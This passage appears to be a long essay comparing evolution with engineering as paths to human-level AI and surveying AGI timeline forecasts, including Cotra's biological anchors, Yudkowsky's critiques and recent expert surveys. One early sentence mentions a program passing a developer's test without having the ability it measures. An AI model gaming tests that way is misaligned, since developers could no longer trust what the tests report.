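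Engineers can also spend years on something that doesn't work yet if they expect it to work eventually. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, and the first British jet aircraft flew in 1941. But engineers can waste those years if their theory is wrong. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't rely on theories. AI researchers, for example, spent decades writing down common-sense facts by hand because they expected this to work.

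Engineers can also choose what to select for, whereas natural selection favours only traits that help organisms reproduce. A developer can keep whichever program reasons best, whether or not it could survive on its own. The risk is that a program may pass the developer's test without having the ability it is meant to measure, like a student who has memorised past exam papers.

Finally, engineers can copy from any design they like. Bacteria swap genes fairly freely, but a bat can't acquire feathers from a bird. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design for translation, and within a few years other developers were using it to write text and recognise images. Engineers can also copy a trained network's weights to thousands of machines in minutes, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

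### What a gradient adds

Technological progress probably gets its biggest speed advantage over natural selection from gradients. Suppose a network has n weights, and a single number, the loss, measures how badly it is doing. The gradient is a list of n numbers, one per weight, each giving how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A method called backpropagation computes the whole list with about twice the computation needed to run the network once. Every weight can then be adjusted at the same time in a direction that reduces the loss. Testing one random mutation shows only whether that change helped, which is at most one bit of information if the mutation is simply kept or discarded.

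The difference is easy to calculate when the loss is shaped like a round bowl:

L = ½(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The gradient points directly away from the bottom, so one step of the right length in the opposite direction removes all the loss. A mutation moves the weights in a random direction, at an angle θ to that line. The best step in that direction removes only a fraction cos²θ of the loss, which averages 1/n for n weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so the best step in a random direction would remove, on average, about one part in 175 billion of the loss.

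The gap can be much smaller for real networks, because their loss surfaces aren't round bowls and their gradients are often noisy. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games by making many random changes to the weights and combining the results. They needed only 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard gradient method. Nobody can compute a gradient for some other choices, such as the invention of the transformer, because they can't be made in tiny steps the way a weight can be adjusted. Researchers rely on theory and trial and error for those.

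### How fast selection can add information

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay calculated limits on how fast a population can gain information through evolution. In his model, each position in a genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. He found that if new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, as one would expect from discarding half of the candidates.

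Sex raises the limit. In a random population, the number of good positions has a mean of G/2 and a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the mean by about 0.8 standard deviations:

gain per generation ≈ 0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G

Mixing the survivors' genes restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again. With 10^8 positions, the gain is about 4,000 bits per generation.

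Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls this result irrelevant to any living species. In 1995 he derived his own limit of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair, and he says it holds with or without sex. A species whose pairs have four young could gain at most one bit per generation, and only part of that would go to the brain. Worden counts the information in visible traits, so a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown.

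Worden's main objection is that MacKay adds up the effects of genes. The parts of an eye have to work together, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This seems right for the origin of a complex organ, but less so for adjusting one that already works. Animal breeders, for example, have greatly increased milk yields by treating the effects of many genes as roughly additive.

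Sex also affects how much information a species can keep in spite of harmful mutations. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a low limit, but he added a note that a simulation with sexual reproduction had failed to match his result. Wei Dai, a programmer, found that the limit rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same rule. If μ is the mutation rate at each position, selection can maintain about 1/μ positions without sex and up to 1/μ² with it. At roughly the human rate of 10^−8, that is about 10^8 positions without sex and up to 10^16 with it. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 positions, which is between the two limits.

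There is also no agreed way to measure this information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a measure called reproductive information, on the grounds that only natural selection can plausibly explain high values of it.

If Worden is right, very little of the human brain's design is new. The last two million years cover about 80,000 generations of 25 years each, so at less than one bit per generation the brain gained under 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, which is about four pages of plain text. Someone who had already built an artificial ape might therefore have only a short addition to make, though even a short addition can be hard to find. For example, a password of 80 random bits takes up ten bytes, but a computer making a billion guesses a second would need about 38 million years to try every possible password.

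### What evolution had that engineers lack

Evolution's testing ground, the real world, already existed, whereas developers have to pay for a simulation or wait for real events. Developers also have to avoid harmful failures, but natural selection depends on unsuccessful organisms dying. No hospital would let a robot learn surgery by practising on patients, because it would kill some of them.

Evolution could run a vast number of tests at once. If Cotra's 10^21 animals lived for a month on average, about 10^31 animals lived over a billion years. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because in MacKay's and Worden's models a species doesn't gain information in proportion to its population. An extra trillion worms make rare mutations more likely to appear, but they mostly repeat tests already happening in other worms. Much of the computing in Cotra's evolution anchor may therefore have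 contributed very little to human intelligence.

Evolution had billions of years, while AI researchers have had decades. Computers can partly make up for the shorter time by playing years of a video game in an hour. But nobody can speed up a five-year medical trial in the same way, and chip factories take years to build.

### Money, demand and harder ideas

Natural selection continues whether or not anyone wants the results, but technology depends on people paying for it. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has matched it since, because too few people would pay the fares. British funding for AI research collapsed after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report for the government in 1973. Demand can also help, as when video game players paid for much of the development of the graphics chips that researchers later used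 to train neural networks.

Progress may also require more researchers as the easier ideas run out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, but sustaining that rate in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. At 2014's productivity per researcher, the number of researchers working in the early 1970s would have achieved growth of only about 2 percent a year.

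A technology can improve at a steady rate while the research effort behind it grows rapidly. Forecasters who extend a trend in computing or algorithms are therefore also assuming that the number of researchers will keep growing, or that AI will start doing a large share of the research.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technology continues evolution by other means. According to his law of accelerating returns, any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. On his account, DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, brains later made technology possible, and engineers now use computers to design better computers.

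In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave a simple model. Let V be the power of computers and W the knowledge of how to build them. Computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computer power:

- V = aW
- dW/dt = bV

Together these give V = V₀e^(abt), which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

The model assumes that knowledge never gets harder to find. If each discovery instead becomes harder in proportion to what people already know, then dW/dt = bV/W. Since V = aW, dW/dt equals the constant ab, and computer power grows only linearly. Bloom and colleagues found that chips had kept improving exponentially, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

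Since 1999 Kurzweil has forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test, a version of Turing's imitation game, by 2029, and he repeated the date in 2024. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, whose rules require two-hour interviews. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations, so the forecast looks much better than it did to most people in 1999. However, passing the test isn't the same as reaching human-level AI.

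Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. According to Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that matching a brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card sold in 2023, did about 8 × 10^13 operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. That is about 400 times less per dollar than he forecast, though lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap.

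Yudkowsky also recalls asking Kurzweil why he expected computers to keep improving at the same rate for decades after they matched people. If AIs could think thousands of times faster than human engineers, the rate should change. Kurzweil answered that research by AIs was what would keep the trend going. His answer seems inconsistent with a law based on acceleration, although new ideas could become harder to find, and finding them could take up much of the extra research.

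The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, published *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a collection of criticisms of Kurzweil with his replies. In the book, the biochemist Michael Denton argued that organisms are fundamentally unlike machines. An organism's parts form, repair and reshape one another, and a protein folds itself into a shape that depends on the whole molecule, whereas people assemble machines from separate parts. Kurzweil replied that engineers could adopt biological principles. This counters the claim that such principles are out of reach, but Denton's examples show how far engineers were from using them. Neither argument helps much in deciding whether a program needs these principles to do cognitive tasks.

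The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory. He objected to Kurzweil's plan to reach machine intelligence by copying human brains. He thought that intelligence that developed in a digital medium would suit that medium and might be nothing like ours, and that imitating a person was therefore the wrong test. Developers have since achieved strong results without copying brains, as Ray's argument would suggest. But they trained their programs on human writing, and the programs are also good at imitating people.

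### Byrnes on who designs the learning algorithm

Some people have proposed copying natural selection, arguing that it is the only method known to have produced general intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* lists this among several popular arguments for how to build AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained why he expected developers to use a different method.

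Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system. A child's learning corresponds to training, and an adult's abilities correspond to the trained program. In this comparison, human programmers do the job that evolution did. Byrnes rejects an alternative view in which people write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one. On that view, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm can then learn and think without further help from the search, as a person can without waiting for evolution.

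Byrnes argues that automated search suits algorithms that take little computing power to run and are too complicated to write by hand. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, for example, and nobody can write down everything that distinguishes a truck from a bus. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, such as "things tend to be made of other things", but one run may occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each trial of a new learning algorithm took months, a search could make only a few dozen trials in a decade. Byrnes thinks that developers would inspect each result and form a theory of what went wrong, because the few dozen bits of information from such a search aren't enough to design an algorithm from scratch.

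A search may also produce something inefficient. If a neural network has to store and retrieve items, and its designers didn't foresee this, training might build a makeshift memory out of matrix multiplications. A programmer would have used the computer's actual memory, which is much faster.

If Byrnes is right, the time to human-level AI depends on how long people take to think of a good enough learning algorithm, which could be five years or fifty. Estimating how much computation evolution used would not help predict this, so the evolution anchor is irrelevant as a best guess.

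Researchers have since given automated search a larger role than he described. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google had already reported in 2020 that a program could evolve simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and that it rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a population of game-playing programs to discover a rule for learning from rewards. The rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. People still chose the framework for each search, so Byrnes could count both as limited searches within a human design, but the second produced a rule that its designers had not thought of.

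Language models are a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. He doubted that a trained network could both start with broad knowledge and keep adding to it on its own, partly because training rewards a network for already knowing an answer as much as for working it out. He admitted that GPT-3 had some of this ability. Later models have much more of it, as their scores on unfamiliar puzzles show, though their weights stay fixed while they work. Gradient descent, a simple outer algorithm written by people, produced this ability without anyone designing it.

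### AlphaEvolve as a mixture of the two

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines selection with some of the engineers' advantages. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores but keeping some variety.
2. It shows them, with their scores, to a language model and asks for an improvement.
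3. The language model writes a change to the code.
4. A computer runs and scores the new program, which enters the database if it is promising.

This is natural selection with a language model, instead of random mutation, as the source of variation. Random mutations would nearly always stop a program from running. The language model has read a huge amount of code, so its changes usually make sense, and it can combine ideas from unrelated programs. It can still make mistakes, which the scoring removes.

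One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible, using a method that also works on larger matrices when applied repeatedly. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. It did this by improving a program that uses gradients to search for such methods, over 15 successive mutations. So selection was improving a gradient search, and the changes were suggested by a language model also trained by gradients.

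DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. The results were worse when the developers removed the evolutionary part and kept asking the language model to improve the same starting program. They were also worse with a smaller language model, so both selection and informed variation contributed.

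AlphaEvolve could manage with thousands of suggestions from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, typically needed millions. The number of trials evolution took is a poor estimate of how many a search with better suggestions will need. But a computer could score attempts at every one of these tasks, usually within hours. Nobody has an equally fast and reliable score for good judgement in running a company, so a developer would again have to wait to see how decisions turned out.

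### Learning that dies with the learner

Human technology advanced far faster than human genes, and some people expect AI to make a similar sudden leap. Quintin Pope disputed this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). In most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only small changes to the genes remain. People can use culture to pass on part of what they have learned.

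Pope gives a deliberately rough estimate. A brain that updates itself twice a second performs about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution performs one. If culture keeps just one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative, which nobody has measured, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture still advances about 100 times as fast.

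Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They use most of their computing to train a single large model rather than millions of much smaller ones. Even if they could reuse all the computing from earlier models, the gain would be modest, because each new model uses much more than the last. He does think progress could speed up for other reasons, such as AI doing AI research or gathering its own training data.

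Today's AI systems, however, lose some of what they learn. A model may spend hours working out how a company's software behaves, but the next copy has to start again unless someone saves the first one's notes or trains on them. If developers found a reliable way to keep what millions of copies learn each day, the models might improve quickly for much the same reason that people did. Developers already train new models partly on the work of older ones, so they have probably made some of this gain already.

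### Pretraining and the newborn zebra

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, gives each model a great deal of human culture at once. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that this was the wrong place to start. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say next but has no goal in the world by which to judge whether saying it was right. Animals learn from the consequences of what they do. Squirrels learn without schooling, and Sutton thought that anyone who understood how they learn would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

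Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Evolution prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining, which Karpathy called "crappy evolution". He thinks the resulting models are more like ghosts than animals, because they are imitations of people based on what people have written. He also thinks their intelligence may end up as different from that of animals as planes are from birds.

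The comparison between pretraining and evolution is loose. Byrnes points out that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, so genes can't specify each connection individually. Genes probably supply instincts and a very good way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies mostly knowledge. Karpathy acknowledges the difference and suspects that models would reason better if they remembered less.

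A forecaster mainly needs to know how much of evolution's work human writing replaces. Writing records the results of intelligence, so a developer who trains a model on it may avoid most of the search that produced intelligence. If Sutton is right, such a model still lacks the ability to learn from experience, and more text won't supply it. Developers now combine text with experience by pretraining a model on text and then rewarding it for solving problems. This has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

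### Yudkowsky's case against biological dates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues with a series of forecasters, some of them imaginary, who try to date AI from biology. He says that the date depends on the hardware available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI becomes possible at the first time t when

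H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where H is the available hardware, K is knowledge, and R is the hardware required by people who know that much. Forecasters can graph H. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody can graph K or R, and that biology supplies only one point, the amount that evolution needed using methods very unlike ours.

He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He says they also use computation too differently. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another, sometimes with far fewer total operations.

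The comparison with energy goes too far, because the brain's computation gives some indication of what would be enough to match it, and its energy use doesn't. A computer with enough speed and memory could run the brain's own algorithm, if someone knew it, but no amount of knowledge guarantees that a computer could do so on 20 watts. Still, the brain's computation is little help in predicting when anyone will know what to run. Yudkowsky argues that if matching an animal's hardware were nearly sufficient, supercomputers should long ago have given robots a spider's agility and vision.

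He also argues that such estimates are predictably too high. Researchers look for methods that need less computing, so the most efficient method known today will probably not be the most efficient in 20 years. Cotra had allowed for this by halving the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at such a rate, methods from 2006 should have matched any AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computing, which he found absurd. He was right that her rate was too low. At the threefold yearly improvement that researchers later measured, the factor over 15 years would be about 14 million. But that measurement also suggests that forecasters can describe much new knowledge with a single growth rate, which he had doubted.

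### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky had conceded much of this a few weeks earlier in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes, and he accepted that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He used the model to decide which probabilities were hard to defend. According to the model, by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run they might conceivably need, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2060, at least 10 percent by 2036, and about two in three by 2100.

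He repeated the point in his reply to Yudkowsky. If a costly method would work, then by the time someone can afford it, someone will probably have used it or a cheaper one. The cost of the brute-force method is then a soft upper bound, even if nobody ever uses that method. Yudkowsky answered that the method might not work at all. He expected that simply enlarging GPT-3's design to the size of a brain would produce something not much better than GPT-4 turned out to be.

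Karnofsky and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether the method would work. An upper bound on its cost is useless if it fails, and counting neurons can't show that it will work. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing design probably would, given decades of improvements. Progress since 2021 supports his view so far, but developers have changed the training a great deal, so nobody has tested the unmodified design Yudkowsky meant.

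Yudkowsky also cited a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of around 2050 fitted it. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that "a few decades" may have been a sensible answer for the last few decades. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. If it arrives in the 2030s, his forecast will have been 20 to 30 years too early, which is fairly accurate given that nobody knew how to build such a machine.

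### The argument over who was right

Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gave both Yudkowsky and Cotra some credit. Yudkowsky had expected AI before 2050 because either deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks) would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander judged this reasoning basically correct, with deep learning succeeding first. But the new kind of AI that would have made Cotra's measurements useless had not appeared. He saw only one important change in the trends since her report, in about 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering.

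Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. By rough estimates, GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4, yet it was far more capable, partly because it could spend longer on a problem. Cotra's model has no term for this, and critics of the review thought it was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted. A defender of Cotra replied that longer reasoning gives a large gain once, but users pay for it on every task, and for hard enough tasks it soon costs more than hiring a person. On this view, longer reasoning brought progress forward by a couple of years but didn't change the longer trend much.

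The critics also objected to the evolution anchor. More than 90 percent of its computing comes from nematode worms, which seem to have had almost nothing to do with how people evolved. Alexander had noted that the high and low anchors cancel out, but the critics answered that a method that produces absurd estimates deserves less trust even when they cancel. This is a fair objection to using 10^41 FLOP as a possible best guess, but a weaker one to using it as an upper bound, since including irrelevant worms only raises the bound.

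Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a network runs at a time, as an example of a possible shortcut, but said he didn't expect it to go anywhere. Developers have since adopted it widely. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its adoption supports his general claim that AI would come to use computation in ways the original estimate didn't describe. But mixture-of-experts was also a gradual improvement to neural networks that forecasters could include in their figures for better algorithms, which is how Cotra had hoped to deal with such surprises.

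## How views of mind and evolution change the forecasts

Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon developers would find the right methods, but neither doubted that a digital computer could run them. A forecaster who does doubt this has to multiply two numbers:

P(human-level AI by year T) = c × F(T)

Here c is the probability that digital machines can do what a brain does, and F(T) is the chance that human-level AI arrives by year T if they can. Suppose a forecaster sets c at 0.6 and thinks that, if digital machines suffice, there is a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2035 and a 90 percent chance by 2060. The overall chances are:

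- by 2035: 0.6 × 50% = 30%
- by 2060: 0.6 × 90% = 54%

The median moves a long way. It is no longer 2035 but the year when F(T) reaches 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent, which is about 2056 if F(T) rises in a straight line between the two dates. Anyone who sets c below 0.5 has no median at all. (The formula covers only digital machines. Someone who thinks, like Chalmers, that engineers could build some other device if digital computers fall short should add a term for that.)

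The forecaster should also revise c as evidence comes in. If 2060 passes without human-level AI, c should fall from 0.6 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. Successes should raise c. For example, suppose the forecaster had given machines a 60 percent chance of learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles by 2026 if digital machines suffice, and a 20 percent chance if they don't. Now that machines have done so, c should rise from 0.6 to about 0.82.

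A belief that evolution was lucky moves some of the probability to later dates, because it implies that a suitable program is harder to find. It doesn't lower c, since a computer may still be able to do what a brain does even if the brain arose by a fluke. For example, a second forecaster might be sure that digital machines suffice, but see an even chance that intelligence was a fluke and that developers must repeat the search for it. If both are true, the forecaster expects a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2035, 50 percent by 2060 and 80 percent by 2100. If not, the chances are the same as in the first example, reaching 98 percent by 2100.

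| Forecaster's view | By 2035 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts about computers or evolution | 50% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| A 40% chance that digital machines can't do it | 30% | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| An even chance that evolution was lucky | 35% | 70% | 89% | 100% |
| Both doubts | 21% | 42% | 53% | 60% |

The two doubts give almost the same forecast for 2035 but differ by 30 points by 2100, so it is hard to tell from a person's forecast for the next ten years which doubt they hold. Any luck in evolution's search delays only developers who have to repeat that search.

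### What a conditional median hides

Published forecasts often give only F(T). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, which Tetlock and Karger (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as 339 people from industry, universities and policy. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the spring 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

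The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. To remove the assumption, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 20%
- by 2050: 40%
- by 2065: 60%

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). That happens between 2050 and 2065, probably around 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

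This calculation is only rough, because the two medians come from separate questions and may be different people's answers. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 100, 80 and 40 percent chance of ever arriving, and a 90, 20 and 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if it ever does. Multiplying the medians, 80 and 50 percent, gives 40 percent. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 90, 16 and 20 percent, and the median of those is 20 percent.

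To be consistent, someone who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century must put c at 0.8 or higher, because AGI can't be more likely to arrive than to be possible. The remaining 20 percent includes arrival after 2100, a war or a ban that stops the research, and systems that cost too much to meet the definition, so it shouldn't be read as doubt about digital machines.

The forecasts are also harder to interpret because the panelists were predicting what panelists will agree on. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the institute's reporting of a different question, which asked what share of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can be very different. If everyone expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", nearly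 everyone may still consider rapid progress unlikely. The institute corrected its wording. Its AGI question does ask for a probability, though a cautious panel could take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

An older forecast suggests that recent progress has changed when forecasters expect AGI more than whether they expect it by 2100. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a 1 percent chance of AGI by 2030, about 20 percent by 2050 and about 75 percent by 2100. The test was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. In 2026 the institute's superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance before 2100 and a median date of 2047 if AGI arrives this century, which implies about a 40 percent chance by 2047. The definitions differ,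 but it seems that the chance of AGI by mid-century has doubled while the chance by 2100 has hardly changed.

The panel may still be underestimating the pace. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

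The earliest dates are for something narrower than human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update, in August.

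Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second system has to pass a harder version of the Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so it needs physical skills that the first doesn't.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For that round, it invited researchers at nearly 20,000 addresses, about 10 percent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. The median date for high-level machine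 intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one program passes a Turing test and several exam and game tests | August 2028 |
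| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": a harder Turing test, tests of knowledge and programming, and a physical assembly task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, assuming that it happens before 2100; about 2057 without that assumption |
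| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see what would remain of any occupation if machines could do every task better and more cheaply. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and phrasing probably contribute. For comparison, allowing for the 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree on AGI before 2100 moved the Forecasting Research Institute's median by about seven years. The wording of a question can therefore change a forecast far more than moderate doubt about whether AGI will arrive this century.

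Some of the remaining spread in forecasts comes from differences in who is surveyed. AI Impacts probably surveys too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, earlier than those of large expert surveys.

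### Disagreement about principle, methods and pace

Two people who both expect human-level AI in 2060 may disagree about whether digital machines can achieve it. One may think they probably can't, while the other may think they can but that developers are using the wrong methods.

Few experts seem to doubt that computers can, in principle, match natural intelligence. When Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, four of them (3.9 percent) said that AGI could never be achieved. AGI was defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed.

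In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom measured this doubt more precisely. They asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and let people answer "never" for each. Of 170 respondents, 7 said the chance would never reach 50 percent, and 28 said it would never reach 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they calculated average dates. The median respondent expected an even chance by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

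Doubts about current methods are much more common. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent that current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent that they are enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had asked a similar question for its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, and 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The difference between the polls may reflect a year and a half of progress, but the questions and samples also differ.

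Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts current methods, although people sometimes cite him as if he thought machines could never match us. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by Alliancy in September 2026, reports his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and these would also run on digital computers. Much like a belief in lucky evolution, his doubt affects F(T) but not c.

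Researchers can think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll, 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 researchers thought this and also that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Presumably most of them expect the breakthrough soon.

Forecasters can seem far apart on pace even when they agree about minds and methods. According to the AI Futures Project, one of the main reasons Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland give different dates is that Kokotajlo thinks time horizons currently double every 4 months and Lifland thinks every 4.5. Over ten doublings, that difference adds up to five months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that both men moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

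In autumn 2026 the argument about pace depended on data from inside the AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a METR report on how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If human-level AI were eight years away at the old rate, doubling the pace would cut the wait to four years, and METR's range would give anything from less than three years to more than six. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

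In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees with the fast forecasts. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than those forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted. The findings of METR and Naam could both be true, since METR described well-specified tasks and Naam messy ones. A forecaster then has to decide how much of human-level work is messy.

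The accuracy of short-term forecasts hasn't settled who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What surveys of digital minds measure

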